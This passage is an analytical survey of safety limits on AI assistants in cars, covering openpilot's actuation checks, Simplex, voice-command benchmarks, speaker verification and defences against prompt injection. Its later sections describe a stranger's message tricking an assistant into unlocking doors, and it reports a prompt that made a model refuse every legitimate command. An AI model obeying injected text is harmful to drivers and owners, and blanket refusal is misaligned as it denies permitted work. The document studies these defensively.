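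Another rule limits how far the commanded curvature can differ from the measured curvature if the car doesn't follow the command. Above 10 m/s, the difference may be no more than 0.002 per metre, and if it grows beyond that, the panda accepts only commands that start to reduce it. If a driver holds the wheel straight, the command therefore doesn't keep growing against them, and the car doesn't swerve suddenly when they let go.

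The panda calculates the measured curvature from the car's speed and rate of rotation, and the rate limit also varies with speed, so a false speed would weaken both. On Fords, the panda compares two separate speed messages and withdraws permission if they differ by more than 2 m/s. It also withdraws permission if the main speed message has a wrong checksum or the car marks the reading as unreliable.

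comma has warned about a modification that shows how much depends on this reading. It feeds the car's steering ECU a false speed of 5 mph, and the ECU then applies the heavy torque that a driver needs for parking, even on a highway. In comma's view, no safety code outside that ECU could make the modification safe.

### Language models behind the same kind of limits

In autumn 2026 three researchers used openpilot to let general-purpose language models control a Toyota Corolla. *GPT-6 is a Better Driver than Grok & Claude* (Walford, 2026) describes their benchmark, DrivingBench, in which each model had to steer the car through a 134.7-metre course of small cones in a parking lot.

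The models had three tools. One returned camera images and the state of the car, one set a motion, and one stopped the car. A motion command consisted of a direction, a steering percentage, a speed, a duration and a short reason. Each new command replaced the previous one. When a command expired, the car began to brake, so it stopped if the model took too long to answer.

The software limited the vehicle's speed to 3.5 m/s (about 8 mph) and the steering wheel's rotation to 100 degrees per second. It would trigger an emergency stop if the vehicle exceeded 6 m/s. A person also sat behind the wheel, ready to brake.

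GPT-6 Astra covered 49% of the course on its first attempt and finished on its second in 5 minutes and 22 seconds, averaging 0.42 m/s, far below the cap. No other model finished. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 45% at best, Grok 4.6 reached 11%, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 6% on all three of its attempts. Ten of the eleven attempts failed, though every command stayed within the limits.

The caps limited the damage that bad driving could do, though they couldn't make the models drive well. A car at 3.5 m/s (about 8 mph) has about a fiftieth of the kinetic energy it has at 90 km/h, and braking at a moderate 3.5 m/s² stops it within 1.75 metres. The same caps would be useless on a public road, where a car moving that slowly is itself a hazard.

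### When doing nothing is not safe

comma's older post states that in a system with a supervising driver, "doing nothing is always a safe option". Most of the panda's design follows from this. It can block a message, but it can't brake or steer on its own initiative. For a sudden jerk of the wheel this is the right approach, because blocking the command removes the danger.

This argument is less convincing when a stopped car is in the way. On 21 September 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into five crashes in which cars with comma's devices hit stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the investigation covers an estimated 30,000 devices and that, besides the three deaths, four of the crashes injured 11 people. NHTSA's early review suggests openpilot "may not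 have adequately detected or responded to" the vehicles ahead.

The regulator has not reached a finding on a fatal crash in Louisiana, and comma told it that the device involved appeared to be running third-party software. If the early review is right, no limit on commands would have helped, because the device never sent a command to brake. The panda left braking to the driver. comma's safety document is more careful than the post and describes driver alertness as necessary but not sufficient.

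Because the code is open, anyone can compile firmware for the panda with the limits removed. comma requires third-party versions to keep the checks on excessive actuation and pass the full set of safety tests, and it bans those that don't from its servers. A ban may discourage developers, but it doesn't stop the modified code from running in a car.

### Simplex: a simple controller in reserve

A design called Simplex handles cases where blocking a command is not enough. A complex controller runs the system in normal conditions, and a much simpler, thoroughly verified one takes over before the complex one can do harm. Lui Sha and colleagues developed Simplex at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, and Sha explained the reasoning behind it in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*.

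Sha's introductory example is sorting a list. A fast, unverified program sorts the list first, and a slow, verified one then runs on the result. The slow program finishes in a single pass if the list is already in order and sorts it if not. The user always gets a sorted list, and usually gets it quickly, whether or not the fast program has bugs.

For a machine, Sha's method begins with the simple controller. Engineers work out the set of states from which that controller can always keep the machine within its safety limits. In Sha's formulation this is a region of the form

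xᵀPx ≤ 1

where x lists the quantities that describe the machine, such as position and speed, and P is a matrix that the engineers compute from the simple controller's behaviour. The left-hand side never grows while the simple controller is in charge, so a machine that starts inside the region stays inside. A small program, the decision logic, lets the complex controller act as long as the machine will remain in the region, and otherwise switches to the simple one.

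Braking for an obstacle makes a good illustration. Suppose the simple controller does only one thing, which is to brake at 5 m/s², and the decision logic runs ten times a second. At speed v, it has to switch while the distance to the obstacle is still at least

0.1 × v + v² / (2 × 5)

At 20 m/s this comes to 2 + 40 = 42 metres. An envelope would accept a command to hold 20 m/s whether the obstacle was 100 metres away or 10, because the commanded speed is the same. Simplex distinguishes the two cases because it checks where the command would leave the car.

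Sha supports the design with a simple model in which a program's failure rate is proportional to its complexity divided by the effort spent on it. Under this model, a team with a fixed budget does better to perfect one simple controller than to write three complex ones and combine them by voting. The formula is an assumption, but the advice agrees with the studies in which separate teams made the same errors. Sha also cites the Boeing 777, whose flight computers have a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the older 747's.

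ASIL decomposition, explained in an earlier section, likewise makes the safety case depend on a small trusted part. Simplex also lets the trusted part issue its own commands, as well as refuse others. openpilot is not a Simplex system in this sense because its fallback is the driver.

In a car, the difficulty is finding a simple controller that is good enough. Headlights need only a light sensor and a rule that turns on the low beam in the dark. Driving in traffic is much harder, because a controller that brings a car safely to the side of a busy road has to perceive other vehicles and is no longer simple. The decision logic also depends on its measurements. If the sensors miss a stopped car, the distance in the formula is wrong, and the complex controller keeps control of the car until it crashes.

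### Limits that are too tight or too loose

Every limit will sometimes block a necessary command. When openpilot controls a Ford's speed, the panda rejects any request to brake harder than 3.5 m/s². At that rate, a car travelling at 30 m/s needs 129 metres to stop. Hard braking on a dry road, at a plausible 8 m/s², would stop it in 56 metres. For this reason, comma lists abrupt braking among the situations that openpilot may not handle.

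With a higher limit, a network that misclassified a shadow as a car could brake hard enough to cause a rear-end crash. Comma leaves emergency braking to the car's original system, and the panda blocks any openpilot message that would make the Ford ignore that system.

Engineers also loosen limits so that normal commands don't trip them. To avoid false alarms, the panda allows somewhat faster steering changes than necessary. On Toyotas, openpilot's software commands at most 1.5 m/s² of acceleration, although the safety limit is 2.0 m/s². These margins prevent needless interruptions, but if openpilot's software fails to catch a faulty network's commands, they can reach the full safety limit.

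A single fixed bound can be too loose at high speed. The Ford's maximum curvature of 0.02 per metre is reasonable at 10 m/s, where it produces a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s². At 25 m/s it would produce 12.5 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver. At that speed, the limit on how fast the curvature can change protects the driver instead, but only briefly. If the curvature grows at the maximum rate, the sideways acceleration passes ISO's example limit of 3 m/s² after 2.4 seconds, by which time the car has moved almost three metres sideways.

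### Permitted commands that do harm together

The hardest case for these limits is a harmful sequence of individually acceptable commands. Suppose that on a cold, wet night an assistant turns off the defroster, switches the ventilation to recirculate and turns off the air conditioning, which had been drying the air. Each command is an ordinary comfort request that passes the allow list and the payload check, and all three fit easily within the token bucket from the earlier example. Together they can fog the windscreen until the driver can't see out.

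There are too many combinations of commands for a maker to review each one and forbid the unsafe ones. Twenty functions with two settings each have 2^20, or about a million, combinations, even without counting the order of the commands or the weather. A Simplex-style rule doesn't need a list of forbidden combinations because it checks the resulting state, whatever commands led to it. For braking, the laws of motion give the boundary of the safe region. For the windscreen, someone would have to decide in advance that fogging matters, measure the humidity and the glass temperature, and give a simple controller the authority to turn the defroster back on.

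## Checking who is asking and whether the moment is right

A command to unlock the doors is harmless in a car park and dangerous on a highway, although the door ECU receives the same message in both places. In an example from Afroze and colleagues, whose seven possible decisions appeared in the first section, an assistant may unlock a parked car but should refuse at highway speed. It may need confirmation if the car has not authenticated the speaker, and it should make no tool call if it has no access to the locks.

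A few lines of code can compare a vehicle's speed with a limit, but it is harder to write code that judges whether a request is clear or whether a passenger is allowed to make it. A designer might therefore leave the whole decision to the language model. In September 2026, Afroze and colleagues published a test of how well models make this decision.

### Five models and 202 commands

In each of 202 scenarios, the researchers specified whether the speaker is a driver, a passenger, a child or unknown, whether the car has authenticated the speaker, and whether a recording is suspected. The vehicle may be parked, reversing, stopped at an intersection, moving at low or highway speed, or in an emergency. The reference answer is to refuse the command in 57 scenarios, execute it in 41, make no tool call in 28 and give an emergency response in 16. It is clarification, confirmation or manual control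 in 20 scenarios each.

Besides the three commercial models, the researchers tested two small Llama models that ran on an ordinary graphics card. Every model received the same written policy for choosing among the seven decisions.

| Model | Agreement with reference answers | Wrong executions (of 161) | Legitimate commands refused (of 41) | Confirmation cases correct (of 20) | Manual-control cases correct (of 20) |
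|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.1% | 6 (3.7%) | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.4% | 22 (13.7%) | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 2 (1.2%) | 2 | 16 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 89.1% | 3 (1.9%) | 0 | 19 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 88.1% | 2 (1.2%) | 0 | 19 | 17 |

The three commercial models did far better than the Llama models, but their results were too close to rank them. All three recognised every emergency. The larger Llama model agreed with the reference answers more often than the smaller one, but it wrongly executed 22 commands. The smaller one wrongly executed only 6, partly because it refused so many.

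Confirmation and manual control were weak points. The smaller Llama model got none of these 40 cases right, and GPT-4o missed 4 of the confirmation cases and 7 of the manual-control cases. The Gemini models each missed only one confirmation case but three or four manual-control cases. In the lane-assist example from the first section, the driver is entitled to switch the system off, which probably makes it harder for a model to recognise that the assistant shouldn't do it for them.

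Each Gemini model got 13 of the 57 refusal scenarios wrong. The researchers don't count most of these mistakes as wrong executions, because the model chose another decision that doesn't execute the command immediately. But if a model asks for confirmation when it should refuse, a single "yes" could still unlock the doors at speed.

### A prompt that led the model to refuse everything

Afroze and colleagues also measured how much their written policy helped by giving Llama 3.2 3B three sets of instructions that all used the same seven decisions and output format.

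| Guidance beyond the decisions and format | Agreement | Wrong executions (of 161) | Legitimate commands refused (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 3 | 37 |
| General advice about vehicle safety | 28.2% | 0 | 41 |
| The detailed policy | 40.1% | 6 | 17 |

With general safety advice, the model never wrongly executed a car command, but it also refused every legitimate one. Its 28.2% agreement matches the score of a program that always refuses, because refusal was the right answer in 57 of the 202 scenarios.

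With the detailed policy, the model was more useful but made twice as many wrong executions as with no guidance. A low rate of wrong executions therefore means little unless the maker also reports how many legitimate commands the assistant refused. The researchers ran this comparison only on the weakest of their five models, so a stronger one might not show the same trade-off.

### What the agreement scores measure

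The reference answers follow the researchers' own policy, which was in the prompt of every model in the main comparison. Agreement with these answers therefore measures how well a model applies the given rules, not whether the rules are good. Another manufacturer might reasonably let a passenger unlock a parked car without confirmation, but a model that did so would lose a point here. The researchers corrected some scenarios and answers after a pilot run, and they recommend that future studies use independent annotators.

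The scenarios assume a correct transcript and a correctly identified speaker, so in a real car a model could apply the policy perfectly and still act on a misheard request or misidentify who made it. The benchmark also weights all wrong executions equally, and its scenarios don't reflect how often people say such things, so the 1.2% figure is not an accident rate.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the researchers tested none of the newer models that drove the Corolla in the previous section. Newer models may well score higher, but the researchers are still right that a separate layer must check permissions and vehicle state. Keeping the doors locked above a certain speed requires no judgement, so there is little reason to risk even a rare error by leaving it to a model.

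### Moving the rules into code

Afroze and colleagues did not build this enforcement layer. The best evidence about rules in code comes from *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026), which tests assistants in a simulated car. The simulation has 58 tools and 19 rules, one of which forbids using the high beams and fog lights together. A language model plays the user, and the main score counts a task only if the assistant succeeds in all three attempts.

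The best model in Kirmayr and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 58% across the three types of task. GPT-5 handled 68% of ambiguous requests correctly in at least one of three attempts, but only 36% in all three. GPT-5 also followed the rule to check the weather before opening the sunroof in some attempts and not in others. The researchers found that models tend to put completing the request ahead of following the rules. They expect production cars to verify safety-critical actions with a rule-based layer.

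*Policy as Code* (Matveev, 2026) describes a winning entry in a competition based on this benchmark. The language model writes a short program that operates the simulated car by calling functions that contain the fixed rules. The fog-light function, for example, applies the fog-light rule whether or not the model's program accounts for it. Anything that requires interpreting the user's words stays in the prompt.

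This system succeeded in all three attempts on 60.0% of 30 hidden tasks, compared with 13.3% for the organisers' baseline with the same model. The runner-up also succeeded in 57 of 90 attempts, but it succeeded in all three on only 50.0% of the tasks. That supports Matveev's explanation that fixed rules make the assistant more consistent, although the system had other improvements and the comparison can't separate their effects. The system failed at least once on the other 40% of tasks, partly because the model sometimes chose a valid but wrong action.

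Matveev wrote the rules by hand, whereas in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, a language model translates the maker's written policy into rules that conventional software can apply. One rule requires the assistant to close any window that is more than 20% open when it turns on the air conditioning. If the four windows are 25%, 100%, 0% and 10% open, the software returns the draft with two commands to add, to close the first two windows.

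The software also predicts the state of the car after the proposed commands. If a draft turns on the air conditioning and opens all the windows halfway, the software flags it even if every window is currently closed. This catches some of the harmful combinations described at the end of the previous section, but only if someone has written a rule about them. With Claude Opus 4.8, the system was consistent on 53.3% of the hidden tasks, only slightly above the baseline's 50.0%, and it took 19.2 seconds per turn instead of 3.2.

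Both systems run as part of the assistant's software, so neither has the independence that ASIL decomposition requires. A gateway can enforce a rule about speed more independently, as in the earlier example where the platform may turn off the headlights only when the car is parked. But a gateway doesn't receive the conversation, so rules that depend on whether the driver agreed to something have to run closer to the assistant.

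Some researchers prefer to let a language model authorise requests. *LLMAC* (2026) presents a model for general access control, not specifically for cars, and reports 98.5% accuracy. It outperformed conventional rules, which often failed when a decision depended on the time or on relationships between people. That is a fair criticism of the rules tested, but an ordinary program can check the time and a car's speed. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) compares several ways to make language models respect users' permissions and finds that wrong approvals and unnecessary refusals persist.

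### Recognising the speaker

Speaker verification compares a voice with a stored sample and accepts the speaker if the two are similar enough. A stricter threshold keeps out more impostors but rejects the right person more often. Researchers usually report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where both mistakes are equally common.

*Speech After Gender* (2024) reports that two well-known speaker verification systems had equal error rates of 0.80% and 0.92% on a standard test, but 29.00% and 21.52% with speakers whose voices vary widely. Most drivers' voices vary less than that, but people catch colds and shout over road noise. Artificial imitations are a more serious problem. *Extracting Voice Styles from Frozen TTS Models via Gradient-Based Inverse Optimization* (2026) reports that a verifier with a 1.0% equal error rate on real speakers accepted 51.7% of imitated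 voices, though the test did not include a detector for synthetic speech.

Farhadipour, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles*, combined speaker verification with a spoofing detector and reached an equal error rate of 2.08% in a competition. The detector alone had an equal error rate of 0.16% on data similar to its training data, but the researchers describe generalising to other data as a critical challenge.

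NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which cover access to government information systems, forbid authenticating people by voice comparison. The biometric methods they allow must have a false match rate of no more than one in 10,000 and be used with a physical authenticator. These rules don't apply to cars, where an impostor usually has to get in before speaking. A voice check with a 1% error rate may be acceptable for loading someone's seat position, but it is a weak basis for unlocking the doors.

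Verification also doesn't establish the speaker's role. The owner of the car may be sitting in the passenger seat, and a driver who has borrowed the car may have no stored voice sample. Verification would not have prevented the Z20 crash either, because the command came from someone entitled to use the assistant.

Some newer models process sound directly, so they could in principle recognize a child's voice without a separate system. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models act on what they hear. In one test, a child's voice asked questions that are harmless from an adult, such as how to use a power drill. The researchers reminded every model that the speaker's identity and manner might matter.

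When researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro whether the speaker was a child or an adult, it recognised the child 83.1% of the time. When it had to answer the child's question instead, it took the child's age into account only 39.5% of the time. That rose to 85.0% when the researchers stated in writing that the speaker was a child. They also tested GPT-4o Audio with slurred speech, including a request for help to start a car and drive away immediately. The gap was even wider there, with the model recognising the slurring in 92.8% of cases but acting on it in 2.7%.

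These results, mostly from synthesised voices, favour the arrangement that Afroze and colleagues assume, in which another component identifies the speaker and passes the result to the model as text. The accuracy of that component then limits the whole system. If it recognised children as often as Gemini 3 Pro did, even a perfect decision model would treat about one child in six as an adult. Recognising individuals was harder. The best model that Wang and colleagues tested distinguished the owner of a secret from an impostor with 77.2% accuracy in English, compared with 50% for guessing.

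### Detecting a recording

A recording of the driver can pass speaker verification because the voice is the driver's. Replay detectors therefore look for signs that the sound came from a loudspeaker. *Multi-Channel Replay Speech Detection using Acoustic Maps* (Neri and Virtanen, 2026) uses several microphones to measure how much sound arrives from each direction in different frequency bands. A mouth and a loudspeaker spread sound differently, and a small neural network learns to tell the resulting patterns apart.

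Neri and Virtanen compared their method with five earlier ones on a public dataset that includes a moving vehicle. According to *Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2022), the vehicle part has 10 speakers, 3,920 genuine recordings and 7,644 replayed ones. When the training data included the vehicle, the six methods had equal error rates between 9.1% and 22.1% on that part. When it did not, the rates were between 24.2% and 50.0%. The method that did best with the vehicle in its training data had a rate of 50.0% without it, which is no better than chance.

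Even at 9.1%, a driver who gave 20 genuine commands a day would have about two rejected as recordings, which would be annoying. A looser threshold would reject fewer genuine commands but let more recordings through. The dataset also has only one vehicle environment, so the better results don't show how a detector would perform in a different model of car.

Afroze and colleagues include a warning of suspected replay in their benchmark and assume it is accurate. With error rates like these, a maker can't rely on that warning alone for a dangerous function. A speed check on the door locks doesn't have this weakness, because it blocks the command at highway speed whether the voice is live or recorded.

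### Asking the driver to confirm

A driver who is asked to confirm a command can catch an error that every earlier check missed, because they know what they meant. The question has to name the action, though. If a car mishears a request to turn off the reading light as one to turn off the headlights and asks "Shall I proceed?", the driver will probably say yes. Asking "Turn off the headlights?" gives them a chance to notice the mistake.

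The "yes" must also apply to the action the assistant asked about. If the model reads the reply and writes a new tool call, that call may differ from the one the user approved. Matveev's system avoids this by storing the complete pending command and carrying out exactly that command after the user agrees. A parked car may start moving before someone answers, so the system has to check the vehicle's state again before unlocking the doors.

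Conventional code can verify that the assistant asked and the user agreed, as one of the checks in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* does, but it can't always determine whether the assistant should have asked. For a known function, the maker can write a fixed rule, such as requiring confirmation before opening a window more than 25% while the air conditioning is on. Ambiguous requests are harder, and the system was consistent on those tasks only 40.0% of the time.

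A spoken "yes", like a spoken command, may come from a passenger or a recording, or the driver may have said it to someone else. NIST notes that presenting a biometric does not always show that a person intends to authenticate. A camera can capture a face while the person is using the device for something else, and in such cases NIST requires an explicit act such as pressing a button. By the same reasoning, pressing a button on the steering wheel would be better evidence of the driver's intent than a spoken "yes".

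People may also approve requests without paying attention, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Claude Code is a tool in which a language model writes and runs software, and in manual mode it asks the user to approve each risky step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests are probably harmless.

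A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic has an interest in this result, because it was replacing manual approval with that classifier. The testers also worked in a test environment with nothing at stake, whereas a driver has reason to care about the headlights. And the classifier still missed 116 dangerous commands, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can be the only safeguard. But the decline over a session is a good reason to keep confirmations rare, because a driver who has to approve every temperature change will be used to saying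 yes by the time an important question comes up.

Nobody appears to have measured how often drivers approve a wrong vehicle command. The closest evidence is Tivesten and Dozza's 2015 analysis of video from 1,432 car trips, cited in *A Traffic Prediction-Based Individualized Driver Warning System to Reduce Red Light Violations* (2024). Drivers tended to put off tasks such as dialling or reading when they approached a turn or drove faster, but they may not have left enough margin for safety. A driver might therefore delay answering a request to approve a command at a busy junction, or answer it when they should be watching the road.

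A maker can require drivers to operate some functions by hand, as Lynk & Co did for headlights in a moving car. A driver is then unlikely to turn off the headlights by agreeing to something they misheard. The maker should put these functions on a fixed list rather than letting the model decide, because even the commercial models that Afroze and colleagues tested did not reliably choose manual control.

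## What still holds when the model's inputs are manipulated

A fixed list of manual functions also limits the harm when someone deliberately misleads the model. Suppose the maker has left the door locks and lamps off that list, so the assistant may operate them. A driver in a parked car asks it to read out a new message, which comes from a stranger and includes text that reads like an instruction to unlock the doors. If the model follows it, the connected platform sends an unlock command with a valid MAC, just as it would for a genuine request.

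In this example, the model has treated a stranger's text as the driver's request, which is a case of prompt injection. Nobody has broken into the car's software. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) showed in *Invitation Is All You Need!* that such attacks could make deployed Gemini assistants operate devices in a user's home. Google has since added defences.

### The confused deputy

Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which recounts an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in its own directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there, including the company's billing records. When one user named the billing file for the debugging output, the compiler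 overwrote it.

The user had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write. In Hardy's analysis, the compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's, and had no way to specify which one applied. Forbidding writes to the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files exposed, while forbidding them to the whole directory would have blocked users with a good reason to write there.

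Hardy's remedy is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A user without a capability for the billing file can't hand one over, so the compiler can't overwrite that file on their behalf.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the same problem in AI agents: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three differences from Hardy's case. A language model's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt. Authority passes along a chain of people, programs and services. The harmful request arrives inside a document or message rather than as an explicit call to a program. The last service in the chain, like a door ECU that verifies a MAC, can authenticate the caller but can't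 determine whether untrusted text caused the request.

Hardy's remedy is also harder to apply here because a model receives everything as one stream of text, whereas the compiler received the file name separately from its own instructions. If the assistant already holds a capability for the locks, the stranger doesn't need one to operate them through the assistant.

Dewangan and Msahli (2026), in *An Inline Guardrail Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, express the problem formally. Their system, Guarded-V2X, protects language models that process messages between vehicles and roadside equipment. An attacker changes an input x by some amount δ to produce x′ = x + δ, such that

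VERIFY(x′) = true and f(x′) ∈ Y_unsafe

VERIFY checks the message's credentials, f is the whole system including the model and its guards, and Y_unsafe is the set of outputs that break the rules. An insider with valid credentials can send a message that passes VERIFY and causes f to produce an output in Y_unsafe, because a signature proves who sent the message and that nobody altered it, but not how a model will respond to it.

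VERIFY applies to the message that goes into the model, whereas the platform computes the door ECU's MAC over the model's output command, only after the model has made its decision.

### What each protection still guarantees

The table applies the protections from earlier sections to the unlock command.

| Protection | What it still guarantees | Assumption | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
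| MAC | A key holder produced the command and nobody altered it | No outsider has the key | Whether the driver or the stranger caused it |
| Freshness value | The command isn't an old one sent again | Sender and receiver stay in step | A misled model can issue a new command |
| Sender identity (SECV) | The assistant's program sent the command | The TEE and inner kernel are sound, and the program sends its own messages | Why the program sent it |
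| Allow list | The assistant can't command the steering or brakes | The list is right and the gateway is sound | Locks and lamps, which are on the list |
| Payload check or command envelope | The value is within bounds | The gateway or ECU knows the message's layout | "Unlock" is within bounds |
| Rate limit | The number of commands stays below a cap | The limiter runs outside the assistant's software | A single command can be enough |
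| Vehicle-state rule | The doors stay locked and the headlights stay on while the car moves | The speed reading doesn't come from the platform | Everything the rule permits in a parked car |
| Speaker verification | The driver spoke | The error rate is low | The driver asked only to hear a message |
| Confirmation | The driver approves the action first | Ordinary code words the question, and the driver listens | A "yes" from habit |
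| Freedom from interference | The assistant can't corrupt or delay the lock software | The hypervisor is sound | A harmful command that arrives in good order |

The allow list and the vehicle-state rule hold up best because they use nothing from the model or the message. Together with the payload check and the rate limit, they restrict the harm from a misled assistant to, at most, that of the most damaging sequence of commands the maker permits in the car's current state. The maker can work out that sequence without knowing how easily the model is manipulated, and can shorten it by removing functions from the list.

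That bound is better suited to road safety than to theft. At highway speed, the state rule keeps the doors locked whatever the message says. In a car park, unlocking the doors is an ordinary request, so the rule allows it even if a thief standing outside wrote the message.

Speaker verification passes because the driver did speak and the system identified the voice correctly, but the driver only asked for a message to be read out. If the check records only that the driver spoke, the system will treat whatever the model does next as authorized by the driver.

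Confirmation is more useful against manipulated inputs than against most mistakes, because a driver who asked for a message has an obvious reason to refuse when the prompt is "Unlock the doors?" Ordinary code must supply the wording, because a misled model might produce only "Continue?"

Kayondo and colleagues consider a similar threat, in which an attacker takes over an application that already has permission to send a command. SECV can't stop this attacker, but they write that such cases "may be addressed through rate-limiting strategies" and outline two. An application that sends too much would fill its limited message buffer and then lose access. Each application could also receive a random sending rate for each session, so that an attacker couldn't learn much from the timing of messages. They report no test of either strategy.

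A misled assistant still has unaltered code and a valid signature, so it isn't hijacked in this sense, but it could send the lock the same commands as a hijacked one. A cap doesn't stop the first unlock command, and even for lamps it allows many commands over a long period. The earlier example limit, with three tokens and a new one every ten seconds, accepts up to 3 + 0.1 × 3,600 = 363 commands in an hour. Locking out a misbehaving application also lets an attacker disable the driver's voice control by making the assistant use up its allowance.

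*Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (Eslami and Yu, 2025) proposes a structure for driving that relies on a check outside the model. One agent interprets what the user wants and another proposes manoeuvres, but neither commands an actuator. Each proposal is checked against fixed rules on collisions, acceleration, road geometry and traffic law. The analysis is conceptual and includes attacks in which false sensor data or radio messages mislead uncompromised agents.

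Fixed rules should stop a misled agent from swerving into another car, but they wouldn't stop it from driving to the wrong address, which it can do without breaking any physical or legal rule. Like the decision logic in Simplex, the rules also depend on accurate sensor data.

### Screening what the model reads

Another approach, used by Guarded-V2X, is to catch misleading text before the model acts on it. Fixed patterns first block known attack phrases and disguised characters. A small classifier then gives each input a risk score and blocks it if the score reaches a threshold. The main model can retrieve documents only from a signed collection and must give its decision in a fixed format that other software can check. Finally, several judges vote on the decision, and a limiter restricts how often the model can use its tools.

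The judges receive only the action type, risk score and tool name, so hostile text can't mislead them directly. But they also can't compare the action with the user's request, so in the car they would have little basis for distinguishing the driver's unlock command from the stranger's.

If the layers failed independently, the chance of an attack passing all of them would be the product of its chances of passing each one. Three layers that each miss one attack in ten would together miss one in a thousand. But if the same disguise defeats all three, together they still miss one in ten. Dewangan and Msahli acknowledge that their layers may fail together and that the product is therefore optimistic.

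The guards processed 95% of inputs within 118 milliseconds, under the researchers' limit of 150. A car at 100 km/h travels 3.3 metres in 118 milliseconds. By the same measure, the large language models in the comparison took between 4.07 and 4.77 seconds, during which the car would travel 113 to 133 metres. Guarded-V2X handles advice and summaries, and excludes direct actuation and collision avoidance. The screening layers could in principle examine a message before an in-car assistant reads it, but the experiments don't test that use.

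The acceptance rate is the share of attacks that end in an unsafe output. Published rates conflict, so they don't establish how well the guards work.

| Where the rate appears | Unguarded models | Safety prompt only | Simple guardrail | Guarded-V2X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage, results for each model | 100% | 95.8–96.9% | 55.2–63.4% | 54.8–58.4% |
| First stage, description in the text | – | – | – | Below 5% |
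| Final stage, two-turn attacks | 0.6% | – | – | 0.0% |
| Comparison with other guardrails | – | 22.6% | 14.3% | 0.0% |

Dewangan and Msahli explain part of the spread. The first stage used direct attacks, before they had tuned the classifier and without the judges. The final stage tested the complete system against attacks split across two turns of conversation. These differences can't explain why the text gives a rate below 5% for the same stage in which the results for each model exceed 54%.

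The comparison with unguarded models has a similar problem. The paper reports that Guarded-V2X lowered the acceptance rate by 34.1 percentage points compared with GPT-4.5 Turbo in the two-turn test, which is impossible if GPT-4.5 Turbo accepted only 0.6% of the attacks. If the 0.6% is right, GPT-4.5 Turbo gave three unsafe responses in 500 trials and Guarded-V2X gave none, a difference too small to credit to the guards.

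The classifier's figures are also inconsistent. At the chosen threshold of 0.42, it missed 2.0% of attacks and blocked 2.7% of harmless inputs. The reported share of missed attacks rose to 2.4% when the threshold was lowered to 0.30, but lowering the threshold can't let more attacks through. The training and main test data were simulated as well. Layered screening is still a sensible precaution, but a manufacturer couldn't use these results to estimate how many misleading messages would get through.

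### Checking who gave the instruction

Screening judges a text by what it contains, yet "unlock the doors" is a legitimate instruction from the driver and an attack from a stranger. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, therefore define security in terms of context. An action is secure only if it has four properties:

- Task alignment: the agent is still pursuing the task that the user authorised.
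- Action alignment: this particular action serves that task.
- Source authorisation: the instructions behind the action come from authenticated sources.
- Data isolation: information flows only where permissions allow.

Source authorisation requires a function I that identifies which inputs acted as instructions for the action, and a function L that traces each of those inputs to its source. In the car example, function I should return the stranger's message as the cause of the unlock command, and L should return the message's unauthenticated sender. A third function, H, equals 1 if the action serves the user's task and 0 if it doesn't.

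Siu and colleagues define indirect prompt injection as an action with an unauthenticated source and H = 0. The unlock command meets both conditions, since unlocking the doors doesn't help read out a message. Their definition allows outside text to guide an agent when the user wants it to. If someone asks an assistant to follow a recipe from a website, baking at the temperature given there is not an attack. They use "confused deputy" more narrowly than Hardy, for cases where an authenticated user gets an agent to do something the user isn't permitted to do. A passenger persuading the assistant to change the owner's settings would be one such case.

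Their formula for source authorisation has a flaw. It accepts an action if

the source is authenticated or H = 1

But action alignment already requires H = 1, so any action that meets it also meets source authorisation, which adds nothing to the definition. This contradicts one of the researchers' own examples, in which text on a recipe website specifies which payment method a shopping assistant should use. The purchase serves the user's task, so H = 1, yet they call it a violation because only the user should choose how to pay. For door locks, the example is a better guide than the formula. A driver might ask the assistant to let a friend in, and a stranger's message shouldn't then determine when the doors open.

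Nobody can yet compute these functions reliably. Siu and colleagues describe computing I as an open problem in interpretability, the study of how models produce their outputs. Developers can approximate H by asking another language model, but hostile text may mislead that model too.

Even rough approximations of H help, according to results the researchers cite from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the data that AI agents read. Two defences that check inputs or tools against the task cut successful attacks by 86% and 88%. Two that only mark outside text or repeat the user's request cut them by at most 28%. The defence that cut attacks by 86% also lowered success on ordinary tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites a better balance between security and task success for Task Shield, which checks whether each instruction and tool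 call contributes to the user's goal. With Task Shield, attacks succeeded 2.07% of the time, and the agent completed 69.79% of its tasks.

### An untested guard for car software

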